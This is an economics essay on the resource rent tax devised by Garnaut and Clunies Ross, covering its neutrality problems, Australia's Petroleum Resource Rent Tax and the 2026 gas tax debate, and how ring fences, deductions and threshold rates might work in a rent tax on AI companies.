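# The Garnaut–Clunies Ross resource rent tax as a model for taxing AI super-profits

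## How the resource rent tax works and when it leaves investment unchanged

The resource rent tax is a tax on the profits of a single mine or oil field that starts only once investors have recovered their spending plus a set rate of return. The economists Ross Garnaut and Anthony Clunies Ross proposed it in 1975, after Papua New Guinea had received a small and shrinking share of the income from one very rich copper and gold mine. Papua New Guinea enacted the tax within a few years, Australia applied it to offshore petroleum in the 1980s, and more than a dozen other countries have since used some form of it. Supporters say it lets a government take a large part of unusually high profits without discouraging any worthwhile investment. If they are right, the design might also suit artificial intelligence companies, a few of which could earn far more than was needed to attract their investors.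 Economists have debated the supporters' claim, even for mines, since 1975.

### Rent, and earnings that only look like rent

The normal return on an investment is the lowest return, allowing for risk, that makes it worth undertaking. Anything the investment earns above that is economic rent, or super-profit. Boadway and Keen (2009), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Resource Tax Design*, explain that rent appeals to tax designers because a government can take nearly all of it and the investor will still go ahead, since what remains still beats the alternatives. Under competition, rent can last only where something is in fixed supply, such as good deposits in mining, because otherwise new firms enter and drive the price down. Boadway and Keen note that patents, better management, better locations and barriers to competition can also sustain rent in other industries.

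Much of what looks like rent is quasi-rent, meaning earnings that look like rent after an investment is made but were needed to induce it. Boadway and Keen give an example in which exploration costs $10 million and has a one in ten chance of finding a deposit worth $160 million, which for simplicity costs nothing to extract. A finance minister who sees a successful explorer make a profit of $150 million may want to tax all of it. But a tax of more than $60 million on the winner would make exploration unprofitable on average. With a tax of exactly $60 million, the winner keeps $90 million, and a one in ten chance of gaining $90 million just balances a nine in ten chance of losing $10 million. That $90 million looks like super-profit, but without it nobody would have had a financial reason to explore.

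Papua New Guinea's government faced this problem with the Panguna mine, as the World Bank specialist Bryan Land recounts in a chapter of Daniel, Keen and McPherson's *The Taxation of Petroleum and Minerals* (2010). In 1969, before independence, the administration signed an agreement that gave the mine's owner, Bougainville Copper Limited, a three-year tax holiday, a permanent tax exemption for 20 percent of its income and generous allowances for capital spending. The ore then proved much richer than predicted, copper and gold prices rose sharply, and the government's share of the proceeds was low and falling. Officials reasoned that no company would abandon a world-class deposit while it could recover its costs and earn enough to justify the original investment, so they renegotiated the agreement. Under the new terms, the company paid 70 percent tax on income above a 15 percent return on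 capital in any year, compared with a standard rate of one third.

This raised the money but set a poor precedent. In *Uncertainty, risk aversion and the taxing of natural resource projects*, Garnaut and Clunies Ross (1975) warned that investors judge a country's promises by how it has treated existing mines, so changing the terms of one project lowers what investors expect to keep from the next. Even changes that follow clearly stated principles would leave some doubt about every agreement, which "would probably raise the supply price of investment" (quoted in Norman Ireland, 1975, *Contingent Prices for the Property Rights of Natural Resources*), meaning the return investors demand before committing money. The government should therefore settle the sharing rule before mining begins, and choose one that gives it more when a project turns out well, so that it has less reason to seek new terms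 later.

Boadway and Keen add that even a wholly benevolent government has a reason to raise the tax rate once the investor has spent the money. A heavy tax drives the investor away beforehand, but afterwards the mine cannot move. There is decent evidence that governments abandon rigid terms under this pressure. Land reports that when commodity prices rose about fivefold in the years to mid-2008, many governments that had relied on royalties (charges on output or revenue that ignore costs) found their revenue lagging far behind company earnings and reopened their contracts. It is plausible that a resource rent tax would have kept these governments to their original terms, but this is an inference.

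### The calculation

The Panguna formula assessed each year separately, but a mine can have a very profitable year without ever repaying its investors. Garnaut and Clunies Ross's tax is instead based on the project's cash flow over its whole life. Each year, all spending, on equipment as well as wages, is subtracted from receipts. If the result is negative, the loss is carried forward to the next year with interest at the threshold rate, which Australian law calls the uplift rate. Tax is due only once receipts have offset the accumulated losses.

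Suppose a project spends 100 now and then nets 60 a year for three years. The threshold rate and the investor's normal return are both 10 percent, and the tax rate is 40 percent. The last column shows a Brown tax, named after the economist E. Cary Brown, under which the government pays a share of losses when they occur and takes the same share of gains.

| Year | Net cash flow | Balance, with earlier losses carried at 10% | Resource rent tax | Brown tax |
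|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 | −40 |
| 1 | 60 | −50 | 0 | 24 |
| 2 | 60 | 5 | 2 | 24 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| Value today at 10% | 49.2 | | 19.7 | 19.7 |

The project's net present value, the value today of all its receipts less all its costs, is 49.2. This is after allowing 10 percent a year for the use of the money, so all of it is rent. Each tax takes 40 percent of that, or 19.7, and an investor who would have gone ahead without the tax still goes ahead.

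The two columns agree because the resource rent tax is, as Ben Smith (1999) describes it in *The Impossibility of a Neutral Resource Rent Tax*, a Brown tax in which the state borrows its share of the costs from the company. Here the state owes the company 40 at the start. After a year the debt has grown to 44, and the state's 24 of that year's receipts reduces it to 20. By the end of the second year the debt has grown to 22. The state's next 24 repays it, and the remaining 2 is the first tax payment. The arrangement appeals to treasuries because they never have to pay out the 40, but they have to wait two years for any revenue.

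### When the project can fail

A loan is worth its face value only if the borrower is sure to repay. Suppose the same project might net only 30 a year. If it does, it loses 25.4 in present value, and at the end of the third year 33.8 of losses remain with no income left to offset them. In Smith's terms, the state still owes the company 13.5 and defaults on that debt. Under a Brown tax, the state would already have paid its share of the loss.

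If the good and bad outcomes are equally likely, the expected rent is 11.9, the average of 49.2 and −25.4. The resource rent tax collects 19.7 half the time and nothing otherwise, so it takes 9.8 on average, or 83 percent of the expected rent. A Brown tax still takes 40 percent. At a statutory rate a little above 48 percent, the resource rent tax would take all of the expected rent, and the project would not go ahead. The tax would then not be neutral, because a neutral tax does not change which investments are made, or their size or timing.

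Ray Ball and John Bowers, of the University of New South Wales, made this their main objection while the Australian government was preparing its own version of the tax. In *The Resource Rent Tax*, Ball and Bowers (1984) consider a $100 project that will return either $202 or $40 a year later, with equal odds. At a normal return of 10 percent, the project creates $10 of value. A 50 percent tax on returns above $110 takes $46 if the project succeeds, but the investor gets no refund if it fails. The investor's average receipt falls from $121 to $98, which is less than the original outlay even before allowing for time or risk. If the government had refunded half the shortfall below $110 in the bad case, the tax would have cost the investor half of the $10.

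Ball and Bowers describe the tax as a call option that the government holds on every project. A call option is the right, but not the duty, to buy something later at a price fixed today, so its holder gains if the value rises and need not buy if it falls. Options are worth more when the outcome is less certain, so the tax falls more heavily on risky projects. Ball and Bowers compare two projects that each create $10 of value, a fairly safe one that returns $110 or $132 and a risky one that returns nothing or $264. A 50 percent tax takes an expected $5.50 from the safe project and $36 from the risky one, even though they allow the risky one a higher threshold rate to match its higher normal return.

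They expected companies to respond by exploring less, preferring proven areas and methods, signing long-term sales contracts, and combining ventures into bigger projects so that losses would offset gains. The burden would also be heaviest on marginal projects, although supporters of the tax, including the responsible minister in 1983, had said it imposed nothing on them. Their claim is true of a project certain to earn just its normal return. But if a marginal project will earn either 9 or 11 percent and investors require 10, any tax on the 11 percent return, with no relief for the 9, is enough to stop it.

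Ball and Bowers used share and option prices from August 1983 to estimate that a 25 percent resource rent tax, on top of existing taxes, would have taken 81 percent of the value created by Woodside Petroleum, an Australian company close to being a single large project. That figure deserves some caution because it covers one company on one date and relies on a standard option-pricing model whose picture of how oil prices move is, according to Diderik Lund (2009), in *Rent Taxation for Nonrenewable Resources*, not very realistic. But Lund also points out that a tax that rises with gains and stops at zero for losses must collect more, on average, as outcomes spread out, whichever pricing model is used.

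A company can avoid some of this damage if it can deduct a failed project's losses from a successful one's receipts. An investor who owned one good and one bad copy of the project in the table, and could pool them, would pay exactly 40 percent of their combined rent. The ring fence is the boundary that determines which costs may be deducted from which receipts. Garnaut and Clunies Ross wanted to draw it around each project, which prevents this pooling. Lund explains that they knew a wider boundary would relieve more losses, but they worried more that a threshold rate set too high would reward companies for spending money merely to earn deductions. A wider boundary is also little help to a newcomer with only one project.

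### Can a higher threshold rate replace the refund?

A government that might default on its share of the losses could pay a higher rate on them, just as risky borrowers pay lenders more. In the even-odds example, raising the threshold rate from 10 to 25 percent cuts the expected tax from 9.8 to 5.0, which is 42 percent of the expected rent and close to what a Brown tax would take. But a 25 percent threshold is far too generous to a project that cannot fail. If the investor knew at the start that the mine would net 60 a year, the tax would collect only about a fifth of the rent.

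In *The Neutrality of the Resource Rent Tax*, Garnaut and Clunies Ross (1979) conceded that strict neutrality requires a separate threshold rate for each project, matched to the way its investors discount its returns. They advised against setting thresholds project by project, because this would require a great deal of information and leave businesses less certain of the rules. They looked instead for ways to limit the harm from threshold rates that apply to all projects. One remedy, which goes back to their 1975 paper, was to use two or three thresholds, with a low tax rate above the first and higher rates above the others. If the first threshold is too low for some project, only the low tax rate applies to returns its investors needed. The higher rates apply to profits so large that they are probably rent under any reasonable view of the risk.

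Smith asked whether a government that somehow knew everything could do better. The answer starts out as a yes. In Smith's model a company must choose how large a mine to build before it knows how much ore there is. The deposit is equally likely to be any size between zero and one unit, and the company cares only about its average profit. Everything turns on a profitability ratio, q: the price of a unit of output divided by the cost of the capacity to produce it, interest included. If r is the riskless interest rate and r* the neutral threshold rate, then

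1 + r* = (1 + r) × q / (q − 1).

The reasoning behind the formula is simple. When q is 3, there is a one in three chance that the deposit will be too small for the company to use the last dollar of its deductions. A deduction that works only two times in three has to be half as large again to be worth the same. With a riskless rate of 5 percent it must grow by 57.5 percent between building the mine and selling the ore, since 1.05 divided by two thirds is 1.575. When q is 5, the chance of an unusable deduction is one in five, and the neutral threshold is 31.25 percent. (These are rates for the whole period between investment and production, however many years that lasts.)

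At those rates the company builds the same mine it would have built untaxed, but the state gives up revenue because the generous rate needed for the last unit of capacity also applies to all the earlier units, which would have gone ahead anyway. Smith's equations imply that the neutral resource rent tax raises 75 percent of what a Brown tax at the same tax rate would raise when q is 3, and 94 percent when q is 5. When q is 2 or less, the neutral threshold is so high that the tax never collects anything.

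Smith then lets the company make a second decision, whether to pay for drilling that will show if the deposit lies in the lower or upper half of the range. With this choice added, no single threshold keeps the tax neutral. If the deposit is in the lower half, the old threshold is still neutral for the choice of mine size. If it is in the upper half, the company is certain to use its deductions, and the neutral threshold drops to the riskless rate. With q at 3, the law would need a threshold of 57.5 percent for the first case and 5 percent for the second. If the government keeps the higher threshold, companies that learn their deposit is in the upper half build too much. In an extreme case, with q at 5 and a 90 percent tax, the company builds more than twice the capacity that the largest possible deposit could fill, because the deductions pay for it.

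The tax also leads the company to overspend on drilling. With q at 5 and a tax rate of 50 percent, it would pay up to 30 percent more for the information than it is worth. But the tax deters any search for a new deposit that would be only just worthwhile without it, unless the threshold is so high that the tax can never raise revenue. A threshold high enough to protect the search therefore encourages waste once a deposit has been found.

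The tax has a similar effect on the timing of investment. Suppose profitability rises at half the rate of interest, so that an untaxed company would wait until q reached 3 before investing, and the threshold is set at the level that is neutral for that date. The tax then gives the company a reason to invest earlier, because a more profitable mine pays a larger share of its profit in tax. With a 50 percent tax, the company invests when q is 2.6, and the state loses about 8 percent of the revenue it would otherwise have had. With a 75 percent tax, the company invests when q is 1.5 and pays almost no tax. Once a mine is built, the company instead has a reason to delay extracting the ore while its deductions grow faster than interest.

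So no threshold rate is neutral for a company that makes more than one kind of decision, as every real company does. The distortions are worst in Smith's examples when very high tax rates combine with modest profitability, and are fairly small for projects that look highly profitable from the start and pay a moderate rate. Smith adds that few projects look that profitable from the start, because most great mines began as doubtful exploration. Smith objects to assuming that the tax is nearly neutral without checking, but does not recommend going back to royalties, and cites work finding that a resource rent tax generally raises more money than a royalty that discourages investment equally.

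Under a Brown tax of 40 percent, the government pays 40 percent of every cost and takes 40 percent of every receipt, so the company has no reason to change any decision. A resource rent tax can do the same if the government promises to refund its share of any losses that remain when the project ends. That share is then a safe debt owed to the company, so, as Smith notes, it is enough to carry losses forward at the riskless interest rate.

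Governments have mostly declined to promise to share companies' losses. In 1975, Garnaut and Clunies Ross counted it an advantage that the state could share in high returns without the risk of loss that comes with owning part of the mine. Ireland replied within months that a company would pay for a partner who shared its losses, so a state better able to bear the risk was giving up a good deal. Ireland did allow that a government with many projects under way might not be able to raise its share of the initial costs. Forty years later, Lund (2015), in *Optimal resource rent taxation when nations are credit constrained*, still expected many countries to be unable or unwilling to guarantee the payments. Norway can afford to refund oil companies' losses, and does. Australia could have afforded to as well, but the tax it planned in 1984 left the losses with the companies.

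## What Australia's Petroleum Resource Rent Tax has collected, and why

Australia enacted its Petroleum Resource Rent Tax in 1987 at 40 percent of a project's taxable profit, the rate given in the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) to the current regulations. The tax first applied to offshore fields. It covered the Bass Strait fields from 1990, according to the tax news service RegFollower, but did not cover the North West Shelf, a large gas project off Western Australia, until 2012. Parliament also extended the tax to onshore projects in 2012, then removed them in 2019.

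The tax ring-fences each project, as Garnaut and Clunies Ross wanted, although companies can transfer some exploration spending between projects. The Australian Taxation Office's *PRRT deductible expenditure* sorts spending into ten classes, which determine the uplift rate. Unused exploration spending, for instance, grows either at the long-term government bond rate plus five percentage points or at a lower rate tied to gross domestic product. The office's *PRRT augmentation and GDP factor rates* lists these rates as 9.29 and 2.4 percent for 2025. Until 2019, some exploration spending grew at the bond rate plus 15 percentage points. In 2014 that rate was 18.98 percent, enough to double a deduction in four years.

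The tax raised A$1.4 billion in 1992–93. Australia has since become one of the world's three largest exporters of liquefied natural gas (LNG), yet the government's 2026 budget forecasts receipts of A$1.9 billion in 2026–27, falling to A$1.25 billion in 2029–30 (The Australia Institute, *Five facts about gas and tax*, 2026). The institute is a think tank that campaigns for higher gas taxes, but these are the government's own figures. They are not adjusted for three decades of inflation.

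The independent senator David Pocock, another campaigner, cites tax office figures for 2023–24 in *Additional Comments from Senator David Pocock*, published with the report of a 2026 Senate inquiry. Projects liable for the tax had receipts of A$46.18 billion that year and paid A$1.5 billion in tax, about 3 percent of receipts. Their owners were also carrying forward roughly A$283 billion in undeducted spending, about six times the year's receipts.

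### Deductions that grow

Jason Nassios, an economist at Victoria University in Melbourne, traces the low receipts to two features of the tax. Nassios (2026), in *Structural Limits to Resource Rent Taxation*, begins with two equations. The first gives the tax due in year t, and the second gives the stock of deductions that a company takes into the following year:

Tₜ = τ × max(Rₜ − Dₜ, 0)

Dₜ₊₁ = (1 + u) × max(Dₜ + Cₜ − Rₜ, 0)

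T is the tax and τ is the 40 percent rate. R is the project's receipts at the point where the tax applies, D is the stock of deductions from earlier years, C is the current year's spending and u is the uplift rate. The "max" means that a negative amount counts as zero, so a loss only enlarges next year's D. (The first equation leaves out the current year's spending, which companies can also deduct, so the taxable amount is really R − D − C.)

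LNG projects make D very large. A company has to pay for offshore platforms, pipelines, a liquefaction plant and an export terminal before it sells any gas, and building them can take five to ten years. Only the spending on extraction counts towards D, but that is still a large sum. In Nassios's example, a company spends A$10 billion at the start and the uplift rate is 10 percent. Its deductions grow to A$16.1 billion after five years and A$25.9 billion after ten. If production then brought in A$3 billion a year after running costs, and the uplift rate stayed the same, the company would first pay the tax in its seventeenth year of production.

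The law limits how long the margin above the bond rate lasts, which would shorten the wait. But companies keep drilling, and each new well adds deductions. Gorgon, a Western Australian project that cost about US$54 billion, should run for 40 to 50 years with continuing investment. Nassios concludes that even such a long-lived project may never pay much resource rent tax.

The example is less damning than it looks. An investor who spends A$10 billion, waits ten years and then collects A$3 billion a year needs about seventeen years of that income to earn 10 percent. If 10 percent is the normal return, there was no rent to tax before then. Uplift loses the state money only where its rate is higher than the return investors needed.

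There is a reasonable case that it has been. If we treat the tax as a loan to the state, as Smith does, the state's A$4 billion share of the costs would grow to A$10.4 billion over the ten years, compared with A$6.5 billion at the 5 percent bond rate assumed in the example. The margin is supposed to compensate companies for the risk that they never get to use their deductions. That risk is real for a company exploring an unknown basin, but much smaller once the company has found gas and signed long-term contracts to sell it.

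### A price that nobody pays

The second feature is how the tax values gas. The tax covers extraction but not liquefaction or shipping, a boundary that suited the oil and pipeline gas projects of the 1980s. In an LNG project the same owners usually control every stage, so there is no sale at the point where gas enters the plant. The tax rules therefore use an estimated transfer price, the price at which one part of a company is treated as selling to another for tax purposes.

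The usual method sets the taxable price by dividing the gap between two calculated prices. The first is the price the extraction business needs to cover its costs and earn a return. The second, the "netback" price, is the export price minus the cost of liquefaction and shipping. Suppose the first is $3 a unit, the second is $7, and the rules split the difference evenly. The taxable price is then $5. If the export price rises by $4 and costs do not change, the netback price becomes $11 and the taxable price $7. Only half of the increase enters the tax base, so a 40 percent tax takes 20 percent of the increase, even from a project that has used up all its deductions.

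Nassios explains that when a project makes a notional loss, the method can assign too much of that loss to extraction, which also lowers the taxable price. The Treasury has argued for treating profits and losses consistently. It has also considered using the netback price alone, which would assign the whole gap to extraction.

The revenue the state loses this way is unknown because companies' transfer prices are confidential. Nassios shows how the method could shrink the tax base but has no direct measure of the effect.

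### Comparisons with rents and with Norway

Nassios compares receipts from the tax with an estimate of the rents. The Australian Bureau of Statistics estimates the present value of the rents that the country's remaining oil and gas will earn. Nassios divides this by the quantity remaining and multiplies by each year's production. The result was about A$12.9 billion in 2022 and A$18.1 billion in 2023, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up gas prices. Receipts from the tax were A$1.6 billion and A$2.3 billion. That was close to 13 percent of the estimated rents in both years, though a tax on super-profits should take a growing share as prices rise.

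The measure is rough. It depends on expected future rents, not on the profits companies actually made. It is also a national figure, so it presumably includes gas from onshore projects, which have been outside the tax since 2019. Although Nassios calls the ratio "relatively stable", it was about a third earlier, when implied rents were only A$4.6 billion. Still, these problems probably do not explain all of the wide gap between 13 percent and the statutory 40 percent.

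In 2022–23, company tax and the Petroleum Resource Rent Tax from Australia's oil and gas industry came to A$14.3 billion, or 15 percent of the industry's gross operating surplus. The Norwegian figure for 2023 was 48 percent. Gross operating surplus is what remains of sales after wages and other running costs. It was a similar share of sales in both countries, 73 percent in Australia and 79 percent in Norway, so Nassios infers that high operating costs do not explain Australia's low receipts.

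But gross operating surplus does not deduct construction costs, and LNG projects are expensive to build. Norway sends about 95 percent of its gas to Europe by pipeline and has few liquefaction plants to pay for, so more of its surplus is likely to be rent. Nassios also had to estimate the Norwegian industry's costs from those of all mining and quarrying. The Australian figure omits state royalties, which came to about A$3.2 billion in Western Australia and Queensland and would raise the 15 percent to about 18. The Norwegian figure counts only taxes and omits what the state earns as a part-owner of the fields. The difference would still be large after all these corrections, but the 33-point gap does not measure how much rent Australia failed to tax.

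Norway charges oil and gas companies ordinary company tax of 22 percent and a special petroleum tax of 56 percent. Under the special tax, companies deduct investment immediately and the state refunds its share of their losses, much as it would under a Brown tax. Deductions therefore don't accumulate, and revenue arrives sooner once a project is profitable. Norway also owns most of the oil company Equinor and has stakes in many fields. Those holdings let officials see costs and prices directly, which their Australian counterparts cannot do.

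Australia chose a more limited remedy in 2023. Once an LNG project passes a certain stage of production, deductions can offset no more than 90 percent of its receipts in a year. At least 10 percent is taxed at 40 percent, so the company pays at least 4 percent of its receipts. This works like a small royalty, since it applies even to a project that has not yet recovered its costs. The company carries its unused deductions forward at the bond rate, so much of the extra revenue is an advance on later payments. Opposition senators made the same point in the *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report* on the bill.

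In the first results, the number of companies and other entities paying the tax rose from 11 to 16, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *Energy and Resources Working Group meeting key messages 11 November 2025* (2025), but the total payable fell.

### Late revenue or lost revenue

Defenders of the tax can reply that a rent tax should produce low early receipts, and that the revenue is merely late because Australia built most of its LNG plants recently. Companies also pay other taxes in the meantime. *Senate Committee rejects calls for higher gas taxes*, from the lobby group Australian Energy Producers, puts the industry's total contribution at A$21.9 billion in a year. Pocock disputes such totals, citing a Parliamentary Library estimate of A$15.2 billion for 2023–24, compared with the industry's claim of A$21.5 billion for that year.

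The Business Council of Australia told the Senate inquiry that the current regime already takes 53 to 58 percent of offshore projects' profits. It relied on modelling by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Pocock objects that the modelling left out the quarter of exports sold at spot prices and assumed that oil would stay at $120 a barrel. The Superpower Institute, a think tank that wants to replace the tax, put the figure at around 18 percent of the gas sector's profits, calculated on a cash-flow basis. These estimates are so far apart that they must measure different things, and they do little to settle what share of profits the government takes.

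The claim that the money is only late is open to doubt. Deductions earn interest during the delay, so waiting does not make the eventual payment any more certain. The official forecast is for receipts to fall, more than a decade after several of the plants were approved. Companies can also deduct the cost of dismantling old platforms. One industry projection puts the dismantling bill for Australia's offshore oil and gas at A$66.8 billion by 2063.

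Some economists prefer royalties, even though they can discourage some projects. Henry Ergas and Jonathan Pincus argued in 2014, in work that Nassios summarises, that royalties may do better than economists commonly assume when foreigners own much of the industry. Much of the burden then falls on the foreign owners, so a royalty can raise revenue at limited cost to national income. Royalties also bring in revenue from the first shipment and leave less to dispute.

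Queensland's experience lends this some support. The state's petroleum royalties exceeded the whole national revenue from the resource rent tax in both 2022–23 and 2023–24, according to figures from the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis that Pocock cites. Yet offshore waters under national control produced nearly three times as much gas. The comparison shows how reliably royalties raise money in good years. The main argument against royalties is that they discourage projects, and the comparison does not measure that effect.

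### The mining taxes of 2010 to 2014

Australia came close to adopting loss refunds for mining in 2010. A tax review led by Ken Henry, then secretary of the Treasury, recommended that the state take 40 percent of mining gains and bear 40 percent of losses. The government announced this in May as the Resource Super Profits Tax. Companies would have carried losses forward with interest at the bond rate, and the state would have refunded its share of any losses they could never use. This was close to the arrangement Smith had described as neutral. Mining companies put little value on the promised refunds, objected to a new tax on existing mines and ran a national advertising campaign against the plan. Within two months the Labor Party had replaced the prime minister, Kevin Rudd, with Julia Gillard, who negotiated a substitute, the Minerals Resource Rent Tax, with BHP Billiton, Rio Tinto and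 Xstrata. It covered only coal and iron ore, at an effective rate of 22.5 percent. It offered no general refund of losses, and it let companies deduct the market value of mines they already owned. The tax took effect in July 2012 but raised far less than the government had forecast, and Parliament repealed it in 2014.

### The 2026 dispute over a gas export tax

The argument returned in 2026, when war in Iran cut global LNG supply by about a fifth and prices rose. Campaigners proposed a 25 percent tax on gas export revenue, with no deduction for costs. In late March the Senate set up an inquiry, led by the Greens and supported by the governing Labor Party, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Australia Launches Gas Tax Review as War Fuels LNG Windfall* (2026). Henry, by then long retired from the Treasury, told the inquiry he would scrap the Petroleum Resource Rent Tax and "start again."

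Supporters prefer to tax export revenue because it is easy to observe and companies cannot reduce it with old deductions or transfer prices. The consultancy Arthur D. Little estimated for the pension company Future Group that the tax would raise up to A$17 billion a year at current forward prices. Its ten-year estimate of A$80 billion to A$120 billion averages A$8 billion to A$12 billion a year, so the A$17 billion probably applies to good years. The consultancy also found that returns on existing projects would fall from about 15 percent to 13.35 percent, above the 12 percent that Wood Mackenzie gives as the industry's threshold. Wood Mackenzie estimated that the effective tax rate would exceed 80 percent for some companies, and Australian Energy Producers said the tax would make the country "uninvestable".

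Both findings could be right, because a tax on revenue falls hardest on the least profitable projects. If costs and a normal return take up 80 percent of a project's revenue, a 25 percent charge on revenue makes the project no longer worthwhile. Pocock replies that projects facing such heavy burdens already fall short of the industry's threshold and would not go ahead anyway. Garnaut and Clunies Ross raised another concern in 1975, about changing the terms after companies have spent their money. Henry thought any extra return investors demanded for this risk was a "premium worth paying".

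The evidence more consistently suggested that Asian customers would not pay the tax. Treasury officials said long-term contracts and world prices would probably leave the burden on producers, and a finance executive from the gas company INPEX agreed that the tax would directly reduce producers' profits.

On 29 April, before the inquiry had finished, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ruled out new taxes on existing gas exports. Bloomberg Law's *Australia’s Albanese Rules Out New Taxes on Gas Exports* (2026) reported his warning that such taxes would put investment and fuel security at risk during an energy crisis. Australia was then relying on Asian trading partners for fuel. The Select Committee on the Taxation of Gas Resources (2026) reported in May without agreeing on any recommendations, though it invited the government to reconsider once the conflict was over. The May budget did not change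 gas taxes.

In November, 60 economists called for the 25 percent tax or a similar measure. They included the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz and two former heads of Australia's competition regulator, Rod Sims and Allan Fels. Their letter appears in *60 leading economists urge Albanese government to tax gas exports* (2026) on The Point, a news site that the Australia Institute runs. The words "or a similar measure" would allow a design closer to the original idea. Sims now chairs the Superpower Institute, which has proposed a cash flow tax on the whole LNG project, from the well to the export sale. Companies could still deduct their costs, and the tax would not need a transfer price at the plant gate.

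The government has adopted neither version. Its main response to the year's high prices has been to reserve gas for domestic customers. In November Parliament approved a scheme requiring LNG exporters to supply Australian customers with up to 20 percent of their export volumes from January 2028, according to Enerdata's *Australia greenlights a domestic gas reservation scheme* (2026).

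## How a rent tax would apply to AI companies

Published proposals to apply the Garnaut–Clunies Ross tax to AI companies are hard to find, and there may be none. Some economists favour taxing rents in every industry, which would cover AI. Some Australian politicians cite the country's gas tax as a mistake to avoid with AI, but they propose a different kind of charge.

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) argues that governments should leave the normal return untaxed and tax rents heavily wherever they can identify them. In theory, a cash flow tax does this if companies can deduct investment immediately but cannot deduct interest. Korinek and Lockwood see two practical difficulties, both familiar from mining. The government has to treat losses the same way as gains, and a high return may only be compensation for risk.

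Garnaut has also moved towards a general tax. In 2020 Garnaut, Craig Emerson, Reuben Finighan and Stephen Anthony proposed replacing Australia's company tax with a cash flow tax that refunds the state's share of losses. That would be close to a Brown tax on every company, including AI companies. In 2023 Garnaut spoke about the rents earned in information technology.

In the United States, *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a windfall profits tax as option 23, but none of its 34 options is called a resource rent tax. Windfall taxes usually compare one year's profit or price with a benchmark, so they can fall on a company that has not yet recovered its earlier costs.

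Two independent Australian politicians compare data centres with gas. Pocock, in *We Cannot let Data Centres be a repeat of the Great Gas Scam*, points out that Amazon Web Services had taxable income of only A$203 million on Australian income of A$3.4 billion. Google Australia had taxable income of A$483 million on income of just over A$2 billion, and Microsoft's data centre company had no taxable income on income of A$1.5 billion. Monique Ryan makes the same comparison in *We gave our gas away* (2026) and wants the proceeds from data centres to go into a sovereign fund.

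Pocock proposes a 5 percent levy on AI data centres to pay for housing, which would raise A$500 million, according to The Point's *Imagine siding with the tech bros*. If that is a yearly figure, the levy's base is about A$10 billion. The three companies' taxable income was less than A$700 million, so the levy presumably falls on something much larger than profit, such as revenue, and would work like a royalty. A resource rent tax would not address Pocock's complaint for some years either, while the companies are still building.

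### What counts as the project

Garnaut and Clunies Ross could ring-fence their tax around a mine because a mine has one site and one licence. A rent tax on AI could apply to a single model, a data centre or a whole company.

An AI model is the closest match to a mine, since the company spends heavily first and earns revenue later. But a model lasts only about eighteen months before a successor replaces it, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026). Each new model also reuses staff, data and software from the last. Tax officials would have to divide these shared costs between models, and the company would want to assign as much as possible to whichever model was profitable.

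A data centre is easy to find and hard to move. The building lasts 15 to 30 years, though the chips inside are out of date in two or three. Whether a data centre earns much rent is less clear. Wossnig expects competition to drive down the return on hardware, because anyone can rent similar chips, and the lasting profit to go to whoever owns the model. By contrast, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, predict that if AI could do every essential task, chips and robots would be the scarce input and their owners would receive almost all income.

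Current profits fit the second view a little better. Ramzanali reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still unprofitable in October 2026, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta earned large profits from selling AI infrastructure and from products that distribute AI. Some of those profits may come from a temporary chip shortage, so they are weak evidence about the long run. But a rent tax covering only the models would currently apply mostly to businesses making losses. Where one company owns both the model and the data centre, it would also set the transfer price between them, as gas producers do for gas entering their own plants.

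Drawing the ring fence around the whole company removes the need for that internal price, but it also brings in businesses that have little to do with AI. AI and non-AI businesses are also hard to separate. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) asks whether electricity used to produce search results counts as AI use if those results help to produce training data. If the fence covers the whole company, a firm like Google can deduct its AI spending from its advertising receipts, and the tax becomes a general cash flow tax much like the one Garnaut and colleagues proposed in 2020.

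### Two models, taxed apart and together

The choice of ring fence can double the tax. Suppose a company trains two models, one with the costs and receipts of the good mining project in the earlier example and the other with those of the bad project, under the same 10 percent threshold rate and 40 percent tax.

| Year | First model | Second model | Tax with separate fences | Joint balance, losses carried at 10% | Tax with one fence |
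|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 | −200 | 0 |
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 0 | −130 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 2 | −53 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 24 | 31.7 | 12.7 |
| Value today at 10% | 49.2 | −25.4 | 19.7 | | 9.5 |

The two models together earn a rent with a present value of 23.8. If each model has its own ring fence, the company pays 26 in total tax, with a present value of 19.7, or 83 percent of the rent. If one ring fence covers both models, the company pays 12.7, with a present value of 9.5, or exactly 40 percent of the rent.

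The difference is starker if the second model's training run fails and the model earns nothing. The company then loses 50.8 on the pair in present value, but with separate fences it still pays 26 in tax on the successful model. With one fence, it pays no tax and carries 67.6 of losses forward to set against its next model.

Failures are common in AI research, so a company-wide ring fence looks much better for it. As in mining, though, this puts newcomers at a disadvantage. An established lab already paying the tax saves 40 on a failed run costing 100, while a new company with the same failure saves nothing. Growiec and colleagues argue that the cost of training already leaves the market to a handful of companies. A tax that makes failure cheaper for those companies than for their challengers could help preserve the rents it is meant to collect. Refunding losses would remove that advantage.

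### Costs and the threshold rate

Under a cash flow tax, a company deducts the full cost of chips, buildings, power and pay in the year it spends the money. It must also be able to deduct failed training runs, because otherwise the tax would treat the quasi-rents from successful ones as rent. It does not deduct interest, because the threshold rate already allows for the cost of capital.

Research pay would be hard to treat under a rent tax. If a lab pays a researcher millions to stop a rival from hiring them, part of the rent has gone to the researcher, and only personal income tax will apply to it. Companies also pay staff in shares, which uses no cash, so legislators would have to decide whether and when to count shares as a cost. Several AI companies rent computing power from firms that own shares in them. An inflated price for that computing would shift profit to those firms, outside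 the rent tax.

Legislators would also have to decide how to treat money spent before the tax began. Letting AI companies deduct the market value of their existing assets, as Australia's 2012 mining tax did for miners, would cost the government a lot of revenue. A company's market value already includes the super-profits investors expect, so deducting it would exempt all of those profits, and the tax would raise money only if the company did better than the market had predicted. Deducting only what the company had spent would preserve the revenue, but recent investors, who paid a price that assumed no such tax, would object that the state had changed the terms after they invested.

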